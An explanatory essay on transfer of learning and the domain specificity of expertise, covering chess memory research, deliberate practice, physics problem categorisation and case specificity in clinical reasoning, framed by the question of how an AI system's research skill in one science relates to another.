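# Domain specificity of human scientific expertise and the limits of skill transfer

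## What it means for a skill to transfer, and how transfer is measured

Transfer of learning is the effect that learning one thing has on learning or performing another. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the start of the twentieth century, largely because schools depend on it. A pupil, for example, learns arithmetic from an exercise book to use it in a shop. In their encyclopedia article *Transfer of Learning*, Perkins and Salomon (1992) reported that very often the transfer that teachers hope for does not occur.

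The same problem comes up when we ask how well a good chemistry researcher would do in biology. People who build or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) now face a version of it when they ask what an AI system's skill at research in one science implies about its skill in another. The answer matters most when the other science is dangerous. Governments and AI companies want to know whether a system that gets better at research in general will also get better at the specialist work behind weapons.

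### Domains, experts and distance

A *domain* is a body of knowledge and tasks that people learn as a unit, such as bread baking, chess or organic chemistry. Nobody has settled how broad a domain is. A bread baker who learns to make pastry has entered a new domain if bread baking counts as its own domain, but not if it counts as part of cooking. The claim that a skill "does not leave its domain" therefore means little unless the speaker says how broad the domain is.

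*Expertise* is the ability to think effectively about problems in some area. An experienced baker, for example, can feel that a dough needs more water and knows what will go wrong without it. The National Academies' *How People Learn* (2000), a survey of research on learning, reports that experts differ from novices in having extensive knowledge, which affects what they notice and how they organise it, and not simply in memory, intelligence or general strategies.

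Skills vary in how general they are. *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) gives examples across this range. Knowing how to calibrate one instrument is useful in a very small subfield. Multiple regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several variables, is useful in many fields. Knowing to avoid confounded variables (two things that change together, so that nobody can tell which one caused the result) is useful in every science.

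Transfer can also be near or far. *Near transfer* occurs between tasks that are much alike, as when someone who drives a car rents a small truck and the steering wheel and gear shift trigger the right habits. *Far transfer* occurs between tasks that share little on the surface, as when a chess player applies the rule "take control of the center" to politics. Both examples come from Perkins and Salomon, who warn that near and far are intuitive notions with no strict measure.

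One of their cases does not fit the labels. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle about moving rings of different sizes among three pegs, and psychologists have rewritten it as a story about three monsters who pass crystal globes to one another under logically equivalent rules. The two versions have the same structure but look very different, so anyone who judges by surface features has to call transfer from the rings to the monsters far transfer. Other writers distinguish near from far transfer by setting. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) defines near transfer as transfer from one school task to a highly similar one, and far transfer as transfer from school subjects to life outside school.

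In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) proposed describing transfer along nine dimensions instead of a single distance. Some dimensions concern what transfers, such as the kind of skill, and others concern where and when, including the subject, physical place, time passed and social setting. They argued that researchers who disagreed about far transfer had been comparing unlike cases, and that estimating a single overall effect size for it is misguided. They concluded that there is substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but that nobody has tested the conditions critical to many of the key questions.

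Their scheme is particularly useful for thinking about scientists. A chemist who joins a biology department changes subject to some extent but little else, since she still works in a laboratory among scientists and writes papers. A chess player who enters politics changes nearly everything, so poor transfer from chess to politics would be weak evidence about how well the chemist's skills transfer.

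Studies of scientists compare two kinds of experts. A *domain expert* is skilled at research and works on the subject of the problem, while a *task expert* is skilled at research but new to that subject. A task expert is like a French chef planning a Thai dinner, who knows how to time the dishes and run a kitchen but doesn't know Thai ingredients.

Schunn and Anderson applied the distinction to psychologists. They gave a problem about memory to four professors who studied memory (domain experts), six professors of social and developmental psychology who had done little or no work on memory (task experts), and thirty undergraduates. The labels depend on the problem as well as the person, so the developmental psychologists would have been the domain experts if the problem had been about child development.

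### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Whether skill in chemistry transfers to biology can be a causal question or a predictive one. The causal question is whether training in chemistry improves performance in biology. The predictive question is whether people who score high in chemistry also tend to score high in biology, for whatever reason. They could do so even if training in chemistry did not improve performance in biology.

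Suppose there are three pairs of students, each made up of two students who reason equally well. In each pair, a coin toss decides who takes an extra term of chemistry. All six students then take exams in chemistry and economics.

| Student | General reasoning | Extra term of chemistry | Chemistry score | Economics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | strong | yes | 90 | 80 |
| Ben | strong | no | 75 | 80 |
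| Carla | average | yes | 75 | 60 |
| Dev | average | no | 60 | 60 |
| Elif | weak | yes | 60 | 40 |
| Finn | weak | no | 45 | 40 |

The two sets of scores rise together. Their correlation, a number that runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, is about 0.85. A college that saw only the chemistry results could make a good guess at the economics results. Yet the extra term did nothing for economics. The students who took it average 75 in chemistry against 60 for the others, and both groups average 60 in economics. General reasoning is a common cause: it raises both scores, and the chemistry lessons left it where it was. (Chess is a real case, since chess lessons do not raise general ability, however clever the people who play.)

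Ben and Carla both score 75 in chemistry, but Ben scores 20 points higher in economics because part of Carla's 75 comes from the extra term. A score raised by drilling therefore predicts performance in other subjects less well than the same score reached without drilling. Ana and Ben, the strong reasoners, differ by 15 points in chemistry but have the same economics score, so the correlation between the subjects disappears within this pair. Universities select professional scientists for strong reasoning in much the same way, so a weak correlation among scientists is compatible with a strong one in the general population.

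A company that plans to train an AI system on chemistry problems and worries about what else will improve needs an answer to the causal question. An official who has a system's score in one science and wants to estimate its ability in another needs only an answer to the predictive question, as long as nobody has trained the system specifically for the test.

### Putting a number on transfer

For the causal question psychologists have a standard measure, which Taatgen (2013), in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, credits to Katona in 1940. It needs three groups of people, all timed on the same target task. One group arrives untrained, another has trained on some other task, and the last has trained for as long on the target task itself. Then

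$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{untrained time} - \text{time after training on the other task}}{\text{untrained time} - \text{time after training on the task itself}} \times 100\%$$

Suppose students are tested on a set of physics problems. Untrained students need 100 minutes to solve them, students who have spent a week on chemistry problems need 64, and students who have spent the week on physics problems need 40. Transfer is the time saved by the chemistry training divided by the time saved by the physics training, which is 36/60, or 60 percent. A result of 100 percent would mean that the chemistry training helped as much as the physics training, and 0 percent would mean that it didn't help at all.

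The result can also be negative, which psychologists call negative transfer. If the chemistry students had needed 112 minutes, the result would have been −20 percent. Negative transfer also happens when people learning a foreign language use the word order of their own, though Perkins and Salomon note that it typically causes trouble only in the early stages.

Taatgen works through an experiment that Singley and Anderson published in 1985. Students from a secretarial school, all good typists with no experience of text editing, used text editors for three hours a day over six days. Two of the editors, ED and EDT, displayed one line of text at a time, and the third, Emacs, displayed a page. Beginners on ED needed 115 seconds for each correction. On the third day, people who had spent two days on EDT needed 46 seconds on ED, and people who had used ED throughout needed 44. Practice on EDT had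 therefore saved 69 seconds, compared with 71 for practice on ED itself, which gives a transfer of 69/71, or 97 percent. Transfer from the line editors to Emacs was much lower, at 61 and 62 percent for the two planning stages that the experimenters singled out. One of the figures for transfer between the line editors was 105 percent. The measure can exceed 100 percent, and small differences in timing affect it.

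A transfer percentage like this applies only to the amount of training that produced it. In Taatgen's computer model of the typists' learning, transfer shrinks as training before the switch gets longer, because the skill becomes more specialised. If people behave the same way, a week-long experiment will overstate how much a veteran carries over.

Many reports also use a simpler measure. *Transfer*, a National Academies chapter on job training, describes it as percent savings, or how much faster people master the target task after a similar one than with no prior task. The calculation leaves out the group that trained on the target itself. For the chemistry students, percent savings was 36 percent, while the previous measure gave 60 percent from the same data. Percentages from different studies are comparable only if the researchers used the same denominator.

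The formula mostly can't be applied to science itself. A person with no chemistry training would never work out the structure of a new compound, so there is no untrained time to compare against. Researchers also can't randomly assign people to ten years of chemistry or ten years of biology.

### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers use several methods to study transfer. Training experiments, like the one with the typists, give the best evidence on whether training causes transfer, because the experimenter decides who trains in what and can keep ability from being correlated with training. But they are limited to days or weeks of practice, usually on small tasks. Small experiments can also mislead. In 2008 Jaeggi and colleagues reported that practice on a memory exercise raised scores on a reasoning test, but Taatgen notes that several attempts to repeat the result failed.

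Comparisons of people who chose their own training are weaker evidence, but still useful. Perkins and Salomon recount how the psychologist Edward Thorndike compared students who had taken Latin with students who had not, and found no advantage in other school subjects. Abler pupils may choose Latin, so an advantage would have proved little, but finding none is more informative because that kind of selection would have favoured the Latin students.

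Researchers can study transfer without training anyone by correlating performance across tasks. They give the same tasks to many people, or many AI systems, and check whether those who do well on one do well on the others. This shows whether skill at one task predicts skill at another, but not whether learning one improves the other. The correlations hold only for the kinds of people and tasks in the sample, as Ana and Ben illustrate.

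Testing experts outside their field can show which research skills they can use there without retraining. Such tests cannot easily separate training from talent, because professors differ from students in both. To help separate the two, Schunn and Anderson compared two groups of professors who were similar in years since the doctorate and in number of journal articles (41 on average against 36), but differed widely in publications on memory (20 against 1.5). They also divided the undergraduates into a stronger and a weaker half by their mathematics scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. If the stronger half did better, ability might also explain some of the professors' lead.

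The remaining problem was the size of the groups. With four people in one and six in the other, a study can easily miss real differences, and Schunn and Anderson expected to find no difference between the professors in general skills. A strict threshold would have favoured their prediction, so they marked differences as notable up to a p-value of 0.2 (the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if no real one existed) instead of the customary 0.05.

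A more basic limit is that the design leaves out much of what an outsider would lack in a real laboratory. The problem had to be free of jargon so that novices could follow it, and a computer supplied the result of every experiment participants designed. Both features make the test fair to outsiders, but success on such a test is mainly evidence of skill at planning and interpretation, and only weak evidence of the ability to get an experiment to work.

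Studying scientists who change fields lets researchers observe transfer over years of real work, with real stakes and colleagues who judge the results, which laboratory experiments cannot do. But these studies are prone to selection bias. Scientists choose whether to move, the confident and the frustrated probably move more than others, and historians remember the moves that succeeded. Counting every mover, including those who failed, addresses the last problem. The others remain unless something outside the scientists' control pushed some of them to move.

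### Language models and benchmarks

The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models, the programs behind chatbots, which developers train in two stages. In *pretraining*, a program with billions of adjustable numbers repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing on nearly every subject. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure shifts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragments more likely. In the second stage, developers train the model on tasks. They give it examples of good answers, or have it attempt problems in mathematics or programming, score the attempts, and adjust the numbers to make successful attempts more likely. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks for scoring the finished system, such as several hundred chemistry questions with known answers. Because the tasks stay the same, anyone can compare scores between systems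 and from year to year.

The transfer formula fits a pretrained AI system badly. Pretraining has already covered both chemistry and biology, so there is no untrained group, and an experimenter can measure only what further training in one adds to the other. It is much easier to study whether a system's ability in one subject predicts its ability in another, because benchmark scores are easy to collect for dozens of systems at once. As with people, though, a common cause may explain the correlation, since a developer who spends more on computing is likely to raise scores in every subject together.

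## How practice builds expert memory: chess and the role of training hours

A transfer percentage shows how much of a skill carries over from one task to another, but not why the rest doesn't. Psychologists have developed the most detailed explanation by studying chess players. In *Expertise in Chess*, Gobet and Charness (2006) compare the role of chess in psychology to that of the fruit fly in biology.

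Chess is useful for studying expertise partly because it has an exact measure of skill, the Elo rating, which chess federations calculate from game results. Ratings average 1500, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 200. According to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011), a player rated 200 points above an opponent has about a 76 percent chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives a 92 percent chance. Players rated 2200 to 2400 count as masters, and those above about 2500 are grandmasters.

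### What a master sees in five seconds

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how the best chess players think and found little sign that they look further ahead than weaker players. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) recounts that his masters considered about as many moves as weaker players did, and perhaps fewer. But the masters quickly arrived at good moves, while weaker players spent a long time working out the consequences of bad ones.

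Chassy and Gobet point out that de Groot mostly compared grandmasters with players already some 600 rating points above average. Later researchers who also tested weaker players found that stronger players do search more, especially in very complex positions. Experts seem to rely on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and to calculate at length when the position is hard and they have time.

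De Groot also ran a memory test, which has held up better. He gave players about five seconds to look at a position from a chess game they did not know, then asked them to set it up again from memory. Grandmasters and masters correctly placed about 23 or 24 of 25 pieces, and scores dropped sharply below master level. When the same number of pieces stood on random squares, masters seemed to do no better than anyone else, so their advantage was not a better memory in general.

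Chase and Simon repeated the test in the United States with three people: a master, a Class A player (a strong amateur) and a beginner. After seeing a position with 24 to 26 pieces from the middle of a real game for five seconds, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the Class A player about 8 and the beginner about 4. On positions from late in a game, which have fewer pieces and less structure, the scores were about 8, 7 and 4. On random boards the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

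Chase and Simon's master recalled 16 pieces, well short of the 23 or 24 that de Groot had reported. He complained that some positions looked unreasonable and that others came in the middle of an exchange. Chase and Simon then tried nine calmer positions from a book of chess puzzles, and the master scored 81 percent, against 49 for the Class A player and 33 for the beginner. He recognised four of the nine games within a second, yet recalled those hardly better than the rest (83 percent against 79). So he needed to know only the sorts of patterns that turn up in games, not the particular game.

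Chase and Simon argued that a chess master reads a board much as a literate person reads a word. Someone who can read sees the word "bicycle" for a moment and can easily write down its seven letters, while someone who does not know the alphabet has to remember seven strange shapes. Scrambling the letters removes most of the reader's advantage. A *chunk* is a familiar pattern that a person recognises at a glance and holds in memory as one unit. Short-term memory, which holds what we have just seen, has room for only a handful of items. If it holds five chunks of four or five pieces each, a master can remember 20 pieces or more with a memory no larger than anyone else's.

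To find where one chunk ended and the next began, Chase and Simon filmed players copying a chess position that stayed in view. Players usually placed pieces from a single glance within two seconds of each other, so Chase and Simon treated a longer pause as the boundary between chunks and applied the same rule when players worked from memory. Pieces within a chunk tended to defend each other, stand on neighbouring squares or share a colour, while pieces separated by a longer pause were related in these ways little more often than expected by chance. Most of the master's chunks were ordinary patterns. Of the 77, 60 were pawn chains, kings in the usual defensive corner, or clusters of pieces of one colour.

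The master's chunks were larger than the other players', as Chase and Simon had expected, at least at first (3.8 pieces on average in the first chunk, against 2.6 and 2.4). He also remembered more chunks per position, 7.7 against 5.7 and 5.3, though they had expected the number to be about the same. They suggested that he might organise small chunks into bigger groups, or fill in part of the board from general knowledge of how such positions look, but they tested only one master.

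### Random boards, looked at again

Chess masters keep some of their memory advantage on random boards, although psychology textbooks repeated for two decades that they lose all of it. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 experiments in which players saw random positions for ten seconds or less. In 12 of the 13, the strongest group remembered more pieces than the weakest. If skill made no difference, the strongest group would come out ahead in at least 12 of 13 experiments less than 0.2% of the time. The one exception was Chase and Simon's study, in which the master placed fewer pieces than the beginner.

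Stronger chess players have a small advantage in recalling random boards. A player rated 400 points higher recalls about one more piece from a random board, compared with about five more from a board taken from a real game. Most of the experiments had too few players for any one of them to detect such a small difference on its own, which explains why researchers kept concluding that there was none.

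Chunk theory predicts that strong players will recall more pieces than weak players even from random boards. Random placement sometimes produces a familiar group, just as random letters sometimes spell "cat", and players who know more groups will spot more of them. Gobet and Simon tested this idea with CHREST, a computer program that learned chunks from real games. The more chunks it had learned, the more pieces it recalled from random boards, though each further gain took many more chunks. Gobet reports in *Memory for the Meaningless* that CHREST accounts for the difference between strong and weak players.

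Gobet and Simon found no sign that stronger players put more pieces on wrong squares, as they might if they were simply guessing more often. They thought masters might also know the geometry of the empty board better, and there is some evidence for that. Masters' small advantage on random boards is harder to explain with theories that attribute chess memory only to a deep understanding of the position, because a random board has nothing deep to understand. Experts in other fields also remember random material from their own field somewhat better than novices do, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*.

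Knowledge of chess may also help players recall real positions. The psychologists Lane and Chang, whose work the Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes, argue that this knowledge improves recall beyond what stored patterns explain. The skill would still be specific to chess, since the added knowledge is about chess.

### Templates, and how a master finds a move

Chunks of four or five pieces are too small to explain everything that masters can do. Some can look briefly at several boards in a row and reproduce large parts of all of them, which would need far more chunks than short-term memory can hold. To explain this, Gobet and Simon proposed *templates*, which are larger patterns that grow out of chunks a player uses often. Each template has a fixed core and slots for details that vary. A master who recognises a type of position can recall the whole core at once and needs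 to notice only which pieces fill the slots.

A chess master looks at the board and recognises a few familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, each of which takes up one place in short-term memory. Some chunks may bring back a template, such as the usual arrangement of pieces about fifteen moves into a particular opening, and the details of the current position fill its slots. Many of these patterns are also linked in memory to what tends to work in such positions, so recognising them brings a plausible move or plan to mind. The master then checks the move by calculating how the opponent might reply. Players cannot inspect their chunks or templates, so a master may see a good move well before being able to explain it.

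Nobody knows how many patterns, or chunks, a chess master has memorized. Chassy and Gobet cite estimates from 10,000 to 300,000. All are indirect, because they come from estimating how many chunks a computer program needed to match human recall.

Chassy and Gobet estimated how many opening moves chess players know by heart. Players have recorded and analysed the main lines of the opening, the first phase of the game, for centuries. In each of 76,562 games from 2008, Chassy and Gobet found the point at which one player left the recorded lines. They assumed that this player knew the line up to that point, and combined the results with an estimate of how many good alternatives a position usually offers. By this calculation, masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. The figure is rough because it depends on both that assumption and that estimate.

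Chassy and Gobet distinguish this single-use knowledge from knowledge with many uses, such as a general principle about attacking the king. A memorised sequence does not help in any other opening, let alone in another game. If the estimate is anywhere near right, much of what a master has learned could not transfer even in principle.

### Specialists inside one game

If chess skill depends on patterns, even very strong players should be weaker in the kinds of positions they rarely meet. Openings allow a direct test because players usually specialise in a few, and each leads to its own kinds of positions. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), the psychologists Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested expert players of similar overall strength on positions from openings inside and outside their specialties.

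Players remembered positions and solved problems better in their own openings, by about one standard deviation, or 200 rating points. According to Chassy and Gobet, this means that a grandmaster playing outside her specialised openings performs at the level of a master. Players also considered fewer moves in their own openings than in unfamiliar ones, and followed each one further.

This is a large effect for a boundary that outsiders would not notice. But a grandmaster who drops to master level in openings outside her specialty still plays far better than an average club member, so most of her skill carried over, even though the drop was big enough to lose games.

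Bilalić and his colleagues concluded that the search for general problem-solving strategies to teach future experts is unlikely to succeed. Their study gives this some support, since players changed their strategy according to how familiar the position was. But every player was a chess expert. The study shows that familiarity matters a great deal among people with similar general skill, but it leaves open how useful that skill is to someone with no specialised knowledge.

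### How physicists sort problems

The same idea applies to physics, although physics has no ratings. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser gave 24 mechanics problems from a standard textbook to eight advanced physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished one semester of mechanics. Both groups sorted the problems, without pencil or paper, by how they would solve them.

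The doctoral students and undergraduates made about the same number of piles (8.4 and 8.6 on average), but they sorted the problems differently. The undergraduates sorted by the objects mentioned in the problems. All eight put together two problems about rotating discs, and seven put together two about blocks on sloping surfaces. The doctoral students sorted by the law needed to solve each problem. Although two of the problems looked very different, six of the eight doctoral students grouped them because both are solved using conservation of energy. The doctoral students also took longer over the first sort, at 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

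Textbook problems about the same objects often require the same law, so Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new problems that separated the two. Some pairs described the same situation and differed only in the question, which changed the law needed to answer it. An undergraduate sorted the problems entirely by objects and wording. He filed two under energy because they mentioned energy, although solving them required conservation of momentum. A physics professor sorted by the underlying laws and disagreed with the researchers about only one problem. A fourth-year student grouped the problems by law but then split the groups by features such as springs.

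This part of the study describes one person at each level, and the first part had only eight per group. The physicists Mason and Singh repeated the exercise with much larger classes. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, they report that beginners vary much more than the original study suggested. Novices therefore tend to sort by surface features, but some already sort the way experts do.

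The physicists' patterns are more abstract than chess templates, which hold particular pieces on particular squares. The pattern "a conservation of energy problem" covers springs, falling weights and merry-go-rounds, and energy is also conserved in chemical reactions and living cells. If expertise consists of patterns, how far it transfers should depend partly on what those patterns are about. However, the doctoral students' categories came from years of work on physics, and they did not sort chemistry or biology problems in this study.

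### How many hours, and what kind

Acquiring all these patterns takes a long time. As Gobet and Simon recall, Simon and Chase proposed in 1973 that a high level of expertise takes about 10,000 hours, or ten years, of intense practice and study.

The Swedish psychologist Anders Ericsson turned this into a general theory. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993), he, Krampe and Tesch-Römer argued that the kind of practice matters as much as the time spent on it. *Deliberate practice* means activities done specifically to improve performance, usually with a teacher. The tasks target the learner's weaknesses, and the learner repeats them with feedback. The work takes full concentration and is often not much fun. A pianist practises deliberately when repeating a difficult passage slowly until the fingering is right, but not when playing favourite pieces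 for friends.

Their best-known evidence came from violinists at a music academy in West Berlin. Professors picked out ten students who might have careers as international soloists, and the researchers compared them with ten good students from the same department and ten who were training to be music teachers. The violinists estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone at each age. By age 18, the best group had practised for about 7,400 hours on average, the good group about 5,300 and the future teachers about 3,400.

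The order is striking, but the violinists were recalling their childhood practice, and students who learn quickly or enjoy success may choose to practise more. As with Latin and schoolwork, nobody assigned the hours at random. Ericsson and his colleagues nevertheless concluded that deliberate practice explains most of the differences between performers, even elite ones, and that innate ability matters much less than people think.

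Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald tested that claim in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (2014), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) with more than 11,000 participants. They calculated what share of the variance in performance, meaning the differences between people, was associated with differences in practice. A share of 100 percent would mean that a person's practice hours predicted their performance exactly. The share was 26 percent for games, 21 percent for music, 18 percent for sports, 4 percent for education and less than 1 percent for professions.

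The last figure seems the most relevant to science, which is a profession, but it is also the weakest because it rests on only seven results. People in a profession have usually trained for years before anyone measures them, and when everyone has practiced a great deal, differences in practice explain less of the variation in performance. The figure does not mean that scientists don't need training.

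How hours were measured also affected the results. Practice explained about 20 percent of the variance when people recalled their hours in interviews and about 5 percent when they kept logs. Strong performers may overestimate how much they practised. But logs usually cover only a short period, so they may miss years of practice that mattered.

Macnamara and Maitra repeated the violin study in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (2019), with 13 violinists in each of three groups and interviewers who did not know which group each violinist was in. By the age of 20, the good and the best violinists had both practised for about 11,000 hours, and the least accomplished group for about 6,000. Practice explained about a quarter of the variance in performance, compared with nearly half in the original study.

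Ericsson and Harwell responded to the criticism in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice on the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (2019), arguing that many studies in the meta-analysis counted activities that lacked individual guidance from a teacher, clear goals or immediate feedback. When they kept only the studies that met their criteria, the share of variation in performance explained by practice rose to 29 percent, and to 61 percent after a correction for errors in measuring practice and performance.

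He had a point, since the theory is not about hours of playing in a band. But the 1993 study counted all the hours violinists practised alone, whoever had designed the exercises, so the stricter definition would exclude some of the evidence that made the theory famous. The rise to 61 percent also depends heavily on the assumed size of the measurement errors. Practice clearly matters a lot, but it's doubtful that it explains most of the difference between good performers and the best.

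Chess gives the clearest evidence that people need different amounts of practice to reach the same level. The Chess.com article *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess* summarises a study by Gobet of 104 players, in which stronger players had spent more time on chess. Unrated players reported 8,303 hours on average, and International Masters, who rank one title below grandmaster, reported 27,929. But Gobet and Campitelli found that the time players took to become masters varied almost eightfold, from roughly 3,000 hours to more than 23,000, with an average of about 11,000.

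In a review, Campitelli and Gobet concluded that abundant deliberate practice is necessary but not sufficient for chess mastery (abstract quoted by the blogger Dienekes, 2011). They put the minimum at about 3,000 hours and listed other factors that matter, including general cognitive ability and starting at a sensitive age.

### What the hours buy, and what they cost

The two sides in this dispute disagree about how much of the difference between people comes from practice, but both accept that experts need thousands of hours of it. Transfer depends more on what people learn in those hours, and in chess they mostly learn patterns that are useful only in chess. Gobet and Simon describe a 1927 Soviet study in which top masters did better than other people on memory tests that used chess material, but no better on tests that did not. This fits the finding that chess lessons do not raise general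 ability.

On this account, a grandmaster who takes up another game has to learn a new set of patterns. He may learn them faster than most people if he has the general ability that Campitelli and Gobet think contributes to chess skill, but that advantage would not come from his chess training.

Stored patterns can also hinder problem solving. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated this in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. In one, you need exactly 100 litres and have jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 litres. You fill the 127-litre jug, then pour from it to fill the 21-litre jug once and the 3-litre jug twice. After people had done several puzzles that work this way, Luchins gave them one with jugs of 23, 49 and 3 litres and a target of 20. The same method works, but it is much easier to fill the 23-litre jug and pour off 3 litres. Over 80 percent of them missed this shortcut. Psychologists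 call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

The volunteers had used the long method for only a few minutes. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, looked for the same effect in people with years of experience. They showed strong chess players a position and asked for the shortest way to win. One solution was a five-move checkmate that every young player learns. Another, less familiar, took only three moves. Players who missed the short solution then saw the same position with one piece moved, so that only the short solution worked. Weaker players saw only the second position, which showed how hard the short solution was to find when no familiar one competed with it.

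| Level | Average rating | Found the short win when the familiar one was also there | Found the short win when it was the only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 2554 | 100% | – |
| International Master | 2443 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 2305 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 2129 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1895 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 1506 | – | 0% |

All the masters could find the three-move win when the familiar, longer win was unavailable. When both were available, only 18 percent found it, about the same as Class B players who saw the position without the familiar win. Bilalić and colleagues estimated that the familiar win lowered the masters' performance by about three standard deviations of skill. All the players noticed the familiar win first, then looked for a better one for only about ten seconds. Twelve other experts, who had seen both solutions,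 predicted that 74 percent of masters would find the shorter one.

Still, all six grandmasters found it, and the effect shrank steadily as skill increased, so the results do not support the popular idea that knowing too much makes people rigid. Each group was small, though, and the test used a single position built around an unusually memorable checkmate.

Expertise may make people less flexible when they leave their field. In one study that Bilalić and colleagues describe, Frensch and Sternberg changed the rules of bridge, and when the changes went deep, experts had more trouble adapting than novices did. In another, Wiley gave people word puzzles in which knowledge of baseball suggested wrong answers, and those who knew the most about baseball did worst. Bilalić and colleagues set such studies aside because someone who is expert at bridge is not yet expert at a game with different rules.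 That is a fair objection when the question is whether expertise makes people inflexible within their own field, but these experiments are more relevant to what happens when a specialist moves to a neighbouring one. The bridge experts still outperformed the novices at the altered game, so their old habits only reduced their lead.

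## Why doctors who solve one case well may fail the next

Unlike a bridge player facing new rules, a doctor often gets no warning that the problem has changed. A woman who wakes at night short of breath may have pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung, and a doctor who recognises one quickly may miss the other. Medical teachers hoped there was a general skill of clinical problem solving that students could learn once and use on every patient.

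*Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) describes how two research groups, at Michigan State University and at McMaster University in Canada, studied clinical reasoning skill in the early 1970s. Experienced doctors and students at several levels examined standardised patients, people trained to present the same illness in the same way to everyone. The Michigan State participants thought aloud as they worked, while those at McMaster watched a video of the consultation afterwards and recalled what they had been thinking.

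In studies of diagnosis, doctors formed several hypotheses about what was wrong within a few minutes, then asked questions and examined the patient to support or exclude each one. Students worked the same way, so the method could not be what made experts better. Experts produced better hypotheses than novices, though not more of them or sooner, and the accuracy of these early hypotheses strongly predicted the final diagnosis.

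Neufeld, Norman and colleagues (*Clinical problem-solving by medical students*, 1981) tested whether the problem-solving method develops with training. They compared students from three classes with practising doctors, and observed 22 students every year from before their hospital placements until the first year after graduation. Diagnosis and treatment improved with training, but most measures of how people reasoned did not change. The only one of those measures that both rose with training and was associated with better results scored the content of the hypotheses.

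The Michigan State researchers Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka reported a second surprise in their book *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), which was that success on one case was a poor guide to success on another. According to Norman, the correlations were typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If half of all students solve each of two cases and the correlation is 0.2, then 60 percent of those who solve the first case will solve the second, compared with 40 percent of those who fail the first.

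Elstein called this pattern *content specificity*, which implies that people perform unevenly across cases because they know more about some illnesses than others. *Case specificity* is the more neutral term because it describes the pattern without implying a cause.

### Is missing knowledge the cause?

Differences in knowledge are a plausible explanation for the uneven scores. A doctor who has seen many failing hearts and few failing kidneys should do better with hearts, just as chess players do better in the openings they specialize in. Researchers can test this explanation by giving students the same problem twice. If it is right, each student should do about equally well both times.

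In *Knowledge and clinical problem-solving*, Norman, Tugwell and colleagues (1985) had clinical clerks (students on hospital placements) and residents (doctors in specialist training) see a series of simulated patients. Scores correlated poorly even between two presentations of the same problem. Both presentations required the same knowledge, so part of the variation must come from the circumstances of the encounter or from noise in the scoring.

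A much larger study points the same way. Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006), in *How specific is case specificity?*, analysed three licensing examinations taken by 6,342 graduating Canadian medical students. Each examination had about 35 written cases, and each case was followed by questions on what to ask, what the diagnosis was or what to do next. About 80 percent of the error variance (the unevenness in scores that remains after allowing for how good each student is overall) lay between questions within a case, and little lay between cases. If students had known each illness uniformly well or badly, they would have tended to do well or badly on all the questions about a case.

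This finding weakens the idea that the case is the natural unit of medical knowledge, but knowledge may still come in smaller units. A student may know how to recognise a kidney infection but not which drug to give. A single question is also a crude measure, because one slip or lucky guess determines the score.

Careless marking is a less likely explanation for why doctors' scores vary from case to case. *Content specificity and oral certification examinations* studied the 1992 oral examinations for Canadian specialists in internal medicine. Examiners agreed acceptably with one another, but candidates' morning and afternoon results agreed poorly, with coefficients from 0.30 to 0.47.

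In *Case Specificity*, Kreiter and Bergus (2007) ask whether doctors' uneven performance across cases is real or an artifact of measurement. Measuring a thumb repeatedly with a ruler gives nearly the same length each time. In clinical examinations, students see simulated patients at a series of stations while raters fill in checklists. Each station measures a loosely defined skill in a slightly different way, so scores are bound to vary. They point out that psychologists have built theories of how doctors think on what examiners would call measurement error.

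Repeating a case can help to tell these accounts apart. Suppose that performance on two different cases correlates at 0.2. If performance on two presentations of the same case correlated at 0.9, nearly all the unevenness would come from differences between cases, and content knowledge would be the likely explanation. If it correlated at 0.25, nearly all the unevenness would remain even with the content held constant. The 1985 result is closer to the second pattern. Knowledge may still be important, since it is presumably the source of experts' better hypotheses, but a low correlation between cases is weak evidence of how finely knowledge is divided.

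### Some parts of the skill are more general than others

If part of the scatter is noise, it could be masking a general ability. Wimmers (2006), in the doctoral thesis *Developing Clinical Competence*, looked for one in medical students' final scores for clerkships (hospital placements) in ten disciplines. The chapter *Summary and Conclusions* compares three statistical models. In one, a single general ability accounts for everything the ten scores have in common. In another, the scores are independent, as they would be if each depended only on knowledge of its own discipline. Neither fitted the data well. The third, which included both a general ability and specific knowledge, fitted best.

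Grades from the years before hospital work only weakly predicted performance in any one clerkship. Their correlation with the ten final scores averaged 0.19 and ranged from 0.07 to 0.33. It seemed to drop for later clerkships.

Wimmers interprets the general factor as an ability to solve clinical problems, but hard work, ease in talking to examiners or wide reading in medicine could also be the common cause.

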